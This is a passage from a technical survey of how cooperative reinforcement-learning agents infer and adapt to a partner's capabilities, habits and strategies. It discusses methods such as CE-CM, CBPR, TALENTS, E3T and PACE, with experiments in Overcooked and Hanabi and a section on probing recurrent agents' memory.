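The method also applies only where the partner knows both players' true capabilities and can correct the agent whenever its action conflicts with the partner's plan. The recorded behaviour therefore always fits what the partner can do. In ordinary zero-shot coordination, no one would correct the agent's mistakes, and it would have to work out whether a failure came from its own bad plan or the partner's limits.

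### Household chores and Overcooked

In the household experiment, a robot and a simulated person tidied objects across five rooms. The person had one of 20 possible sets of capabilities. One version could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, while a more capable version could do everything except put things down in the bedroom and living room. Each of the 20 runs had five tasks.

CE-CM's estimates were almost perfect within five tasks. The share of the robot's actions that the person corrected fell from about 75% to under 30% with the more capable partner and under 5% with the less capable one. The remaining corrections were partly due to differences in the order of actions. By the end, the robot's plan overlapped with the person's by more than 75% with the more capable partner and more than 95% with the less capable one.

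The less capable partner was probably easier for the robot to predict because that partner had fewer workable plans. If two cooks must chop and serve, taking one job each, they can divide the work in two ways when both can do both jobs, but in only one way when one of them cannot chop.

In the household experiment, the robot also had much of the information that capabilities leave out. Both players knew the cost of each action. For example, moving a plate or bowl cost 1 for the person and 4 for the robot, so in the best plan the person usually moved these items if they could.

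Overcooked offered less guidance because many ways of dividing the work were about equally good. Tisnikar's group used a version with ten capabilities and high-level commands such as "get tomato" and "chop". One type of partner could not handle vegetables, another could not cut or deliver, and a third could not handle plates or deliver.

After five tasks, the agent's estimates of its partner's capabilities had an error of 0.18 to 0.20, or about two wrong in ten. It assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions than an agent that assumed full capability. But the share of actions the partner corrected hardly changed for the first two types of partner and fell only modestly for the third. The agent had learned what its partner could not do but still could not tell which of the remaining plans the partner would follow.

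The estimates probably contributed less than the comparison suggests, because the two agents also planned differently. The agent with CE-CM used a search that ruled out impossible actions in advance, while the other followed a policy it had learned for a fully capable partner.

### Inferring what people can do

People make the problem harder because they do not all follow the best plan. Tisnikar's group recorded 225 games of Overcooked, 15 from each of 15 people. The game blocked certain actions to give each person one of the three sets of capabilities, so the researchers knew which set each person had. The assistant showed its next action in advance, and the person could override it.

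The original method compares the recording with one simulated plan for each capability vector. If a person takes a different but equally sensible route, the agent may reject the correct vector. This happened often, and the method usually kept fewer than ten vectors per task.

A second version, CE-CM-Div, generates up to 50 varied plans for each vector and keeps the vector if any of them is close enough to the recording. The table shows the resulting errors.

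| What the person could not do | One plan per vector | Varied plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The varied plans reduced the error considerably, but the original method was a weak baseline. Tossing a coin for each capability would give an average error of 0.5. The first and third groups each lacked three of the ten capabilities, so assuming they had all ten would give an error of 0.30, and CE-CM-Div was barely better.

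Comparing against more plans also means the agent will more often be unable to tell whether a cook lacks a skill or chose not to use it. A fully capable cook may choose never to chop, so a recording without any chopping fits both a cook who can chop and one who cannot. Tisnikar and colleagues found that estimates were most accurate with a moderate variety of plans.

The researchers made these estimates from recordings after the games ended. The assistant followed a fixed policy throughout, so the study does not show whether people would work better with an agent that used the estimates.

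### What a partner can do and what it will do

A partner who leaves every plate to the ego agent may be unable to carry plates (a capability), may dislike carrying them (a preference), or may expect the other cook to do it (a convention). If the partner cannot carry plates, the agent must always do it. If the partner only dislikes the job, it may still help when the agent is busy. If the partner is following a convention, it might be willing to swap jobs, provided both cooks swap at the same time.

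The agent may never be able to tell these cases apart by watching the partner do its usual job. It could test the partner by leaving a plate where only the partner can easily reach it, but the team may deliver one fewer soup as a result. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest estimating preferences together with capabilities, which CE-CM does not do.

Partners can differ in which conventions they are able to follow. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) trained some partners to follow one convention and others to adapt to several, but none to adapt to all of them. A partner that follows a poor convention might be unable to follow another, or might switch if the ego agent takes the lead. The ego agent trains with both kinds of partner, so it learns to try better conventions before settling on one.

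In one of their games, the players choose actions for 20 rounds, and some matching pairs of actions earn more reward than others. When a partner always chose the action with the lowest reward, the agent tried alternatives for three to six rounds, while most other agents matched the partner's action within three. The agent lost little reward by doing this, earning 36.6% of the maximum with fixed partners, compared with 37.4% for a Fictitious Co-Play agent. With adaptable partners it earned 52.6%, compared with 24.0% for Fictitious Co-Play and 48.1% for the best rival method. The gain came from finding out which other conventions a partner could use, so knowing only its current convention would not have been enough.

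How people play the card game Hanabi suggests that how well someone coordinates depends on more than their own skill. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about them. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated how often a played card should fail if players used only the literal content of the hints, then subtracted how often it actually failed. The difference was 26.2 percentage points across pairs of people. When people played with artificial partners, it was as high as 24.1 points with a partner that chose its hints by reasoning about intent, but only 6.2 with one that did not. The contrast held when the same people played with both kinds of partner, so differences in the players' skill cannot fully explain it.

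A partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also produce a gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the players shared a special code. It also can't show which conventions a pair uses.

Depth of reasoning does not identify a partner's conventions either. Fukushima's group tested artificial agents at five levels, with agents at each level inferring more from past actions than those at the level below, and the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth. But *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) found that, on the conventions people and these agents share, people were not significantly closer to level five than to level two. An agent that correctly judged a person to be a deep reasoner could still misread that person's hints.

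Capability estimates can carry over to new tasks, which gives them one clear advantage over knowledge of conventions. A convention such as walking clockwise is useful only in a kitchen with a loop, but a cook who cannot handle plates has the same limitation in every kitchen. In Tisnikar's Overcooked experiment with simulated partners, the agent learned from five combinations of layout and recipe, then planned for the four it had not seen. The partner could perform a higher share of the actions in the agent's plans than in the plans of one that assumed full capability. For a household robot that does many jobs with the same person, this may make capabilities worth estimating, even if the robot still has to learn the person's habits separately for each job.

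## Conditioning on the partner's strategy

A partner's habits, such as walking clockwise or only ever filling the pot, are more useful to the ego agent in choosing a response than the partner's skill level. The agent has to infer these habits from the partner's play. Many methods split inferring and acting between two networks, as *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (2021) proposed. A network with a memory estimates the partner's strategy from its play, and a second network without a memory uses the estimate to choose actions. The second network is easier to train because it doesn't have to learn what to remember.

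The methods differ mainly in what they estimate about the partner. Some assign it to a cluster of similar partners, while others identify the job it is doing or predict its next move.

### Choosing among specialists

Ni and colleagues train several specialists and let the agent switch between them. Their method starts with a population of agents trained in pairs. To measure how similar two pairs $A$ and $B$ are, it swaps their members and compares the returns:

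$$s(A,B) = \frac{J(A_1, B_2) + J(B_1, A_2)}{J(A_1, A_2) + J(B_1, B_2)}$$

The numerator is the score of the two mixed pairs, and the denominator is the score of the original pairs. A similarity of 1 means that swapping partners does not lower the score. The method caps similarity at 1 and treats two pairs as identical if neither ever scores.

The averages that Gessler's group published for self-play agents correspond to a similarity of 0.99 in Cramped Room and 0.45 in Coordination Ring. Training from a wider range of states raised the Coordination Ring value to 0.74. A low similarity can therefore mean that two pairs follow different strategies, or only that their members handle unfamiliar states badly. In the second case, the method may separate partners who could have shared a specialist.

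Spectral clustering then treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts the network where the links are weak. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one that separates the partners most cleanly. In the Large Room kitchen, it found three clusters among ten pairs. Each specialist trains for the highest average return over one cluster. PECAN uses the same objective but groups partners by skill level instead of compatibility.

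To choose a specialist during play, the agent predicts the partner's intention, meaning the next thing it will do with the "interact" button, such as taking an onion from the pile or putting one in a particular pot. There are 44 possible intentions. One recurrent network per cluster learns to make this prediction from games with that cluster's partners, and a global network learns from games with all of them. At each step, the agent adds up how far each cluster's predictions have been from the global ones:

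$$D_i = \sum_{t'=1}^{t} \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(c^{\,i}_{t'}[j] \,\big\|\, c^{\,\text{global}}_{t'}[j]\big)$$

Here $c^{\,i}_{t'}[j]$ is the probability that cluster $i$'s network assigns to intention $j$ at step $t'$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The agent uses the specialist with the smallest total. Suppose the first cluster's network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the partner fetching an onion, the second cluster's network assigns 0.2, and the global network assigns 0.8. The divergences for the two clusters are about 0.04 and 0.83, so the agent picks the first specialist.

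The partner's actual move does not appear in the formula and affects the choice only through the history that all the networks receive. The method therefore depends on the global network having learned to distinguish different kinds of partner. Until the history contains enough evidence of the partner's kind, the global network's best prediction is an average over all kinds, and the nearest cluster may be the most typical one instead of the right one. The training labels also assume that partners never change their minds halfway through a job, although people do.

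### What the specialists gained

Ni and colleagues trained ten partners with random rewards and tested their agents with ten others in seven kitchens, including the five standard ones. The specialists did at least as well as a single best response in six of the seven kitchens when the cooks could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when each cook could see only part of it. Larger training pools helped both kinds of agent, but helped the specialists more.

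Removing either part of the method, the clustering or the intention-based choice, lowered scores. The details mattered much less. Fixing the number of clusters at two to five gave similar average scores, as did replacing the 44 intentions with the game's six basic actions. Using the whole episode so far worked better than using only recent steps, and choosing again at every step worked better than choosing less often.

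As in the signalling game, the single response may have had no memory. According to the training details, it was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the return from each action and has no memory of the episode unless researchers add one. If it had none, the experiment shows only that using the partner's history beats ignoring it, not that several specialists beat one policy with a memory.

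*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) applied a similar design to Hanabi. Its method, BEACON, sorts recorded games into clusters by convention, trains a specialist for each cluster, and adapts during play using a belief about the partner. BEACON set a new best result for zero-shot coordination with two and three players, and it worked with people about as well as a leading earlier method.

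### Recognising the job a partner is doing

A designer can also list the jobs a partner might be doing and train a specialist for each, whereas the clusters in Ni's method have no names. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) does this with Collaborative Bayesian Policy Reuse (CBPR). CBPR builds on *Bayesian Policy Reuse* (2015), in which an agent with a library of policies keeps a belief about which known task a new one resembles. In CBPR, the task is whatever the partner is currently doing. The jobs in Overcooked include putting onions in the pot, delivering soup and doing both, and everything else is labelled "others".

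The agent stores the partner's most recent actions in a queue $Q$ and updates its belief in each job $\tau$ according to how probable that job makes the whole queue:

$$\xi_t(\tau) = \frac{P(Q \mid \tau)\,\xi_{t-1}(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} P(Q \mid \tau')\,\xi_{t-1}(\tau')}$$

It then combines this with a belief $\beta$ carried over from earlier episodes, weighting $\beta$ by $\rho^t$. After 20 steps, that weight is 0.12 if $\rho$ is 0.9 and 0.82 if $\rho$ is 0.99. In the first episode, $\beta$ starts out giving every job equal probability. The agent picks the specialist most likely to beat a benchmark, which is the average score expected from using the best single specialist for every job.

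A queue of 20 actions worked best, but the update uses the whole queue at every step, so each action counts up to 20 times. If an action is 1.5 times as likely under one job as under another, Bayes' rule would multiply the odds by 1.5 once, but this method can end up multiplying them by more than 3,000. The belief settles quickly, but it can be far more certain than the evidence justifies.

Wang and colleagues paired CBPR with checkpoints of different skill from Fictitious Co-Play training. CBPR did better than their Fictitious Co-Play agent, especially with low-skilled partners, even though that agent had trained with partners of the same kind. The specialist for "others" was essential to this result. The table gives average rewards in Soup Coordination, a kitchen where the cooks do not get in each other's way, for an agent that covered three named jobs.

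| Partner's skill | With "others" | Without "others" |
|---|---|---|
| High | 647.7 | 622.8 |
| Medium | 717.1 | 607.3 |
| Low | 668.9 | 40.0 |

A partner that acts at random represents "others" in training, so the category is close to a label for very low skill. Without it, the agent was nearly useless with beginners. An agent that infers its partner's strategy still needs a response for partners who have no recognisable strategy.

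In a study with 25 volunteers divided among four kitchens, CBPR earned significantly higher rewards than the other methods in most comparisons. Its designers proved that it eventually does at least as well as any fixed response, assuming that the library covers every job a person might do. They concede in their slides for *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* that this assumption is too strong to hold fully in practice.

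Ni and colleagues also compared their method with CBPR, which in their experiments used its own belief update to choose among specialists trained on clusters of partners. For each test partner, they recorded what the agent originally trained with that partner would do. CBPR matched that agent's action more often than their own method did, but scored lower on average. One possible explanation is that this measure of agreement counts every action equally, although many actions make little difference and a few, such as backing out of a blocked corridor, determine how many soups the team delivers.

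### One policy with the cluster as an input

Each specialist needs its own training run. TALENTS, introduced by Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, instead trains one policy that changes with the partner's cluster. It learns the clusters from recorded games between artificial agents, using a variational autoencoder. This consists of two networks: an encoder, which compresses a stretch of play into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder, which uses $z$ and the current observation to predict the agent's next actions. Training maximises

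$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(a_{t:t+H} \mid z, o_t)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid \tau_{t-h:t}) \,\big\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the actions from step $t$ to step $t+H$. The encoder computes its output $q$ from the last $h$ steps of play, and the second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps $q$ close to a simple standard distribution $p$. The decoder can then turn new values of $z$ into plausible behaviour.

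K-means groups similar values of $z$ into clusters. To create a training partner, the method draws a new $z$ from one of the clusters, and the decoder uses it to choose the partner's actions. The ego agent receives its partner's cluster as input and learns an adjustment to its action probabilities for each cluster.

With a stranger, the agent has to infer the cluster. It starts with equal weights $w_c = 1/K$ on the $K$ clusters. After the partner takes action $a^p_t$, the agent calculates a loss for each cluster, $\ell_c = -\log p(a^p_t \mid z_c, o_t)$, which is large if the cluster made that action unlikely. It then updates the weights in two steps, a rule called fixed-share:

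$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, e^{-\eta \ell_c}}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}\, e^{-\eta \ell_{c'}}}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

When the learning rate $\eta$ is 1, the first step is Bayes' rule, since $e^{-\ell_c}$ is the probability that cluster $c$ gave to the action. The second step takes a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight and divides it equally among the clusters. This amounts to assuming that, at every step, the partner switches with probability $\alpha$ to a cluster drawn at random.

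The second step can greatly speed up the agent's response to a change in the partner's strategy. Suppose there are two clusters, and each action the partner takes has a probability of 0.8 under its own cluster and 0.2 under the other. The partner acts like the first cluster for 50 steps and then switches to the second. With Bayes' rule alone, the agent's belief takes another 50 steps to return to even. With the second step and $\alpha = 0.02$, the weight on the second cluster never falls below 0.01, and that cluster has the larger weight after the third action following the switch.

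Li and colleagues found the same problem in Overcooked when they replaced the partner halfway through an episode. A version without sharing kept responding to the first partner's strategy and earned noticeably less in the second half. They also cite fixed-share's mathematical guarantee, which limits the damage an unfamiliar strategy can do. However, the losses in the update measure how well each cluster predicts the partner's actions, and the cluster that best predicts an unfamiliar partner may not be the one whose response delivers the most soup.

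### Where TALENTS won and lost

The TALENTS experiments used a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes, three cooking stations, orders that expire and food that can burn. The table gives average scores with 12 held-out partners. GAMMA, the method from *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, also trains with generated partners.

| Kitchen | TALENTS | GAMMA | Single best response |
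|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 461 | 418 | 387 |
| Hallway | 688 | 377 | 232 |
| Ring | 547 | 454 | 90 |
| Forced Coordination | 28 | 41 | 70 |
| Average | 431 | 323 | 195 |

On average, GAMMA scored 128 points more than the single best response, and TALENTS scored 109 more than GAMMA. Generated partners may therefore account for about half of TALENTS's improvement over the single best response, although GAMMA and TALENTS generate partners differently.

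In Forced Coordination, the single best response did significantly better than the two other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that this kitchen requires a rigid division of labour, while those methods prepare for a wide range of partners, including uncooperative ones. An agent that has learned its only possible job has little to gain from identifying its partner, and acting on a wrong estimate could lower its score.

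The user study collected data from 119 people, before exclusions for inactivity and failed attention checks. Each person played one four-minute round with each of the three agents, all in the same kitchen. Team scores differed significantly between agents ($F(2,166) = 5.76$, $p < 0.004$), and TALENTS scored significantly higher than both alternatives. The $F$ statistic compares the variation between agents with the variation that remains unexplained. The second number in parentheses, 166, depends on how much data went into the test, and it suggests that about 86 people remained in the analysis of scores.

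People also rated TALENTS higher than the single best response for how smoothly the team worked ($F(2,122) = 4.31$, $p = 0.02$) and for trust ($F(2,122) = 3.23$, $p = 0.04$). The study reports no significant advantage for it over GAMMA on either rating, so people may not have noticed the adaptation that distinguishes TALENTS from GAMMA.

### Predicting the partner's next action

E3T predicts the partner's next action from the last five steps, without using clusters, and gives the prediction to the policy (see the section on skill levels). The idea is that if a partner's action probabilities are known in every state, the partner can be treated as part of the environment. The agent then faces an ordinary single-player problem, which standard reinforcement learning can solve.

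Yan and colleagues proved a limit on how much prediction errors can cost. If the predicted probabilities are never further than $\epsilon_m$ from the true ones (in total variation, which runs from 0 to 1), the best response to the prediction loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_m\,\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best response to the real partner. Here $\alpha$ is the largest possible reward in one step, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The limit falls to zero as the predictions become perfect, but it is very loose. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a common setting, it exceeds the largest return the game could offer as soon as the error is above about 0.005. The case for E3T therefore depends on its experiments.

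E3T also does without a partner population. Its training partner is a copy of the ego agent that sometimes acts at random:

$$\pi_{\text{partner}} = \epsilon\,\pi_{\text{random}} + (1-\epsilon)\,\pi_{\text{ego}}$$

The ego agent trains with a copy of itself that, with $\epsilon$ at 0.5, picks one of the six possible actions at random half the time. If the ego agent would certainly take an action, the copy takes it with probability $0.5 + 0.5/6$, or about 0.58, and takes each of the others with probability of about 0.08. The ego agent receives a prediction of its partner's next action, but the copy receives random numbers instead, because some people ignore what their partner is about to do. Training took 1.9 hours, compared with 17.9 for a Maximum Entropy agent and its population. The drawback is that every training partner is a noisier version of the agent itself, so none consistently follows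 a different convention.

The researchers tested the two parts separately, starting from ordinary self-play:

- Adding only the prediction raised the average score in all five kitchens, both with artificial partners and with human proxies.
- Adding only the random actions raised it in four kitchens, but not in Forced Coordination, where an unreliable partner leaves the agent with little to learn from.
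- Adding both gave the highest average.

In a three-player football game, random actions raised the rate of scoring with unfamiliar teammates from 7% to 49% without any prediction.

Yan and colleagues also added the prediction to a Maximum Entropy agent, which then scored higher with artificial partners. This comes close to testing the effect of adding a partner variable to a common best response. But the original Maximum Entropy agent had no memory, so the change also gave it five steps of history, and either the history or the prediction could explain the gain.

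Another experiment, in Coordination Ring, separates the two better. The researchers gave the policy the predictor's internal summary of the last five steps instead of the predicted action. This version had access to the same history but scored lower with the human proxy. A predicted action was apparently easier for the policy to use than a summary it had to interpret, though the result comes from one kitchen.

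The predictions were right about 54% of the time with the human proxy in that kitchen, while random guesses would be right 17% of the time. Always guessing the most common action would be a harder baseline to beat, since the proxy often stands still. When the predictor saw only past states and not the partner's actions, its accuracy fell to 50% and the score fell from 143 to 139. An agent can therefore use this method even when it cannot observe its partner's actions directly.

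Twenty people then played 600 one-minute rounds in total with E3T and a Maximum Entropy agent. E3T scored higher on average, and people rated it more intelligent and more cooperative in every kitchen.

### Rewarding the agent for finding out

The methods so far learn about a partner from whatever it does in view, but sometimes an agent has to move to see what its partner is doing. *Fast Peer Adaptation with Context-aware Exploration* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a kitchen environment where this is necessary and a method for it, PACE. The ego agent prepares dishes in the left half of the kitchen, and its partner delivers them from the right. There are nine recipes, and the partner handles only the ingredients and dishes it likes. A wall hides the lower part of the kitchen, so the agent must walk there to observe its partner, and it gets no reward for the trip itself.

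During training, PACE pays the agent for learning who its partner is. A classifier reads everything the agent has observed and gives a probability for each partner in the training pool. The agent's reward is then

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + c \cdot h(\text{true partner} \mid \text{history})$$

where $h$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct partner. If the agent has seen nothing useful, $h$ is low. A look round the wall raises it, so the agent earns something for the trip straight away. The weight $c$ falls to zero during training, which leaves the agent with only the task reward in the end. With a new partner, there is no correct label and no bonus. The policy instead uses the summary of past observations that it shared with the classifier in training.

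The agent trained with 18 partners and played five episodes with each of nine new ones. The table shows average success rates over the five episodes.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PACE | 0.553 |
| PACE without the bonus | 0.173 |
| PACE without the bonus or the classifier | 0.143 |
| Other methods, including a plain recurrent policy | about 0.1 |

Training the network to identify partners made little difference without the bonus, because the agent soon settled into never visiting the lower room. With the bonus, it went there about once in five episodes. The plain recurrent policy failed even though it could remember earlier episodes. This supports the view that training on the average return can end in a static generalist, although it happened here specifically because the agent had to give up time for information whose benefit came much later.

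PACE also gave up some reward to learn about its opponents in a simple form of poker, where players see each other's cards only if neither folds. In the first ten games against a new opponent, it lost a little by letting more hands reach that point than it needed to. Over 100 games, it won an average of 0.047 per game, compared with 0.027 for the best alternative.

When the researchers changed the partner after five episodes without telling the agent, PACE achieved a success rate of 0.435 over ten episodes, using a separate rule that erased the agent's memory when it detected a change in reward. PACE's advantage may be smaller in ordinary kitchens, where everything is in view. In a later study with people, an agent without a bonus like PACE's beat it.

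### Skills that belong to the ego agent

In Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*, a "skill" is a reusable piece of the ego agent's own behaviour, not a measure of how good the partner is. The agent's upper level picks one of five or six skills, and its lower level carries out that skill until a learned rule ends it. The upper level then picks again. Both levels share a recurrent network, so the choice of skill can depend on what the partner has done.

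Left to maximise reward alone, such an agent often ends up with skills that all do the same thing. The method therefore adds a bonus for making them distinct. It collects game states from episodes with different partners and converts each into a list of numbers $\phi(s)$. The bonus for a state $s$ is high if $\phi(s)$ is similar to states produced by the same skill with other partners, and dissimilar to states produced by other skills:

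$$r_{\text{bonus}}(s) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{s^+ \in P} \frac{e^{\,\text{sim}(\phi(s),\,\phi(s^+))/\kappa}}{\sum_{s' \in P \cup N} e^{\,\text{sim}(\phi(s),\,\phi(s'))/\kappa}}$$

Here $P$ contains the states from the same skill, $N$ contains those from other skills, "sim" measures similarity, and $\kappa$ controls how sharply the bonus responds to differences.

This bonus is called partner-aware because the partner helps determine which states follow, but its formula contains no information about who the partner is. An agent could collect much of the bonus with six distinct routines that it uses regardless of its partner. It can learn to match skills to partners only from the task reward, as other recurrent agents do.

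The method nevertheless scored higher than three alternatives in all five standard kitchens, both with held-out artificial partners and with a human proxy. Ahmad and colleagues also compared it with HiPT, an earlier two-level method, in a study with 19 people. It scored higher in every kitchen, from 60 against HiPT's 46 in Coordination Ring to 198 against 136 in Asymmetric Advantages. In four of the kitchens, the training reward also subtracted 20 points whenever the partner delivered a soup, cancelling the team's reward for that delivery. This encourages the agent to deliver soups itself, whoever its partner is, and may explain some of the method's success.

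### What the agent knows, and when

The methods estimate different things, and they differ in how soon a new partner's behaviour can affect what the agent does.

| Method | What the agent infers | When the estimate can change | Before there is any evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PECAN | Skill level | Between episodes | No estimate for the first episode |
| Ni's specialists | Cluster of compatible partners | Every step | A specialist chosen at random |
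| CBPR | The partner's current job | Every step | All jobs equally likely |
| TALENTS | Cluster of similar behaviour | Every step | All clusters equally likely |
| E3T | The partner's next action | Every step | A prediction from the current state |
| PACE | A summary that helps to tell partners apart | Every step, across several episodes | An empty summary, and a policy that has learned to explore |
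| Partner-aware skill discovery | Nothing explicit | When a skill ends | A skill chosen from the current state |

E3T needs the least evidence, but it also discards evidence the soonest. A soup takes 20 steps to cook, so by the time it is ready, a five-step window no longer shows who filled the pot. A cluster or a job takes longer to identify but stays useful for as long as the partner keeps to it. CBPR's 20 actions are a compromise, since a person may finish one job and start another within an episode.

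Most of these methods should handle the first few steps more carefully. Ni's agent begins with a random specialist, which is usually worse than a common best response, just as obeying a coin toss was in the earlier example with skilled and unskilled partners. TALENTS starts with a tie between clusters and acts on only one of them, so its first choice is also arbitrary. CBPR handles this better because it compares its specialists across all the jobs the partner might be doing, but it can choose only from specialists for single jobs, none of which was trained to do well on average. If an agent chooses again at every step, a poor start may do little harm in a 400-step episode, unless the two cooks block each other straight away.

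Ni's specialists, CBPR's specialists and the TALENTS policy also didn't learn to give up reward to find out which cluster or job they faced, because each was trained as if the agent already knew. QMDP, an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will soon disappear, has the same weakness. This matters little in the standard kitchens, where the partner is always in view. But in PACE's kitchen, Ma and colleagues tested a method that estimates the partner's strategy and falls back on a generalist policy when it is unsure. The generalist rarely made a dish the partner preferred, so the partner mostly stood still and the agent had almost nothing to learn from.

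## Partner inference without a partner label

Most of the agents described so far have a dedicated component that estimates their partner. A recurrent agent trained only for average return has no such component. In principle it doesn't need one, since the best policy with a memory acts as if it were updating a belief about its partner, but ordinary training may not find such a policy. The agent outputs only actions, so researchers have to look for signs of this inference inside the network or in changes in its play.

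### Reading a network's memory

A recurrent network carries information from one step to the next in its hidden state, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as the partner's speed, from those numbers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea. Researchers freeze the agent, record its hidden state $h$ during play, and fit the weights $W$ and constants $b$ in

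$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ plus a constant, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers then test the probe on episodes that were not used to fit it.

If the probe beats chance, the hidden state contains information about the partner's speed, but the agent may not use it. For example, an agent could treat all partners alike but keep count of the soups delivered. Fast partners produce higher counts, so a probe could predict the partner's speed from the count.

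Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counts objects in images. In its last layers, a probe could read the total with over 90% accuracy from the parts of the network representing single objects, but replacing those parts with the equivalent parts from another image did not change the network's answer. The same replacement did change the answer in the middle layers, where probes read the total poorly.

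A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

To test whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and watch what happens. One method, amnesic probing, removes the part of $h$ that the probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's list of weights for a yes-or-no property, the altered state is

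$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and the probe can no longer tell the two cases apart. If the agent then stops adapting to its partner, it was probably relying on that information. If it carries on as before, it may have held the same information elsewhere in the hidden state, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the original experiments with this method found that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the network depends on what the probe reads.

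### A partner with two speeds

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, designed a version of Overcooked in which the ego agent benefits from knowing its partner's skill. The partner can do two jobs, filling the pot and serving the soup. Its skill at each job is set by a cooldown, the number of time steps between its actions, so it may be quick at one and slow at the other. The ego agent has an extra action that sets which job the partner does.

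A simplified example shows how much the assignment of jobs can matter. Suppose filling the pot and serving each take ten actions per soup, and the two cooks work at the same time. The ego agent acts every 2 steps. The partner acts at every step when filling, but only every 9 steps when serving. If the partner fills and the ego agent serves, filling takes 10 steps and serving takes 20, so the pair makes a soup every 20 steps. If they swap jobs, serving takes 90 steps, so the pair makes a soup only every 90 steps. If the partner's two speeds were reversed, the ego agent should fill and the partner should serve.

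The ego agent was a recurrent network trained for 15 million steps. It received rewards for delivered soups and, only early in training, for helping with the cooking. It had no label for its partner's speed and no reward for inferring it. The partner's two cooldowns came from the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9 in training, and from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10 in testing. The values 2 and 3 are in both lists, so 4 of the 25 possible test pairs could also have occurred in training. The new values are also close to the old ones, so this is a fairly mild test of generalisation.

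The researchers compared this agent with three others:

- a network without memory;
- a recurrent network that trained with a single, unchanging partner;
- a recurrent network that trained with the full range of partners but could not set their job.

Across five small kitchens, the full agent earned more than the memoryless agent and the single-partner agent. It also assigned jobs better. The faster a partner was at filling compared with serving, the more time that partner spent filling, and this relationship was strongest with the full agent. The ego agent chooses the assignment, so this is evidence that it acted on what it had learned about its partner, which no probe could show.

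For each kitchen and type of agent, Mon-Williams's group ran the training five times and kept the policy with the highest return. The results therefore show what this training can produce, but not how reliably.

### Why influence mattered

The researchers then fitted probes to predict the partner's speed at each job. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers, as expected, since the agent had not yet seen its partner act. Their accuracy rose during the episode for all three recurrent agents, most for the full agent and much less for the agent that could not set its partner's job.

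Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to represent a partner's abilities when they can influence what the partner does. This fits with when that knowledge is useful. If the ego agent chooses the assignment, the right choice depends on the partner's speeds. If the partner's job is already fixed, the ego agent should usually do the other job regardless of those speeds. Knowing them then helps only when the partner is so slow that the ego agent should take over its job.

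When the researchers gave the ego agent a shorter cooldown, it settled on a policy that did not depend on its partner's abilities, which supports this explanation. In the example above, an ego agent that acted at every step could do both jobs alone and make a soup every 20 steps with any partner. Choosing the right assignment would be better, but training could easily stop at a strategy that requires no knowledge of the partner.

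The probe results are harder to interpret. The single-partner agent had no reason to learn how partners differ, but the probe recovered partners' speeds better from its hidden state than from that of the agent without influence, which had trained with the full range of partners. Training pressure to represent partners cannot explain this result.

The agents' experience during the test may explain part of this result. An agent that sets its partner's job can watch the partner do either job at any time. For the agent without influence, the researchers switched the partner's job halfway through, so before the switch the agent had no direct evidence of the partner's speed at the second job for a probe to detect.

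A recurrent network can also retain information about its inputs without any training. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, showed that a sufficiently flexible decoder could recover the correct belief from the memory of an untrained network, because that memory was a jumbled record of the whole history. Their decoder was more powerful than a linear probe, but the same concern applies here. An untrained recurrent network that had played the same episodes would have been a more demanding baseline for the probes than random numbers.

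The researchers also tested the probes only on partners from the training data, using 16 episodes per partner to fit the probes and 4 to test them. This made the test easier, because a probe could do well by recognising individual partners, without finding a general measure of speed in the hidden state.

The study also gives the ego agent unusually direct control over its partner's job. A dispatcher of delivery robots has this kind of control, but a cook in ordinary Overcooked does not, and nobody can change a person's job by pressing a button. An ego agent can still influence an ordinary partner indirectly, for example by filling a pot so that the partner has soup to serve. The study does not test whether this indirect influence is enough to make partner inference worthwhile.

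### A change of partner, and agents that cannot see

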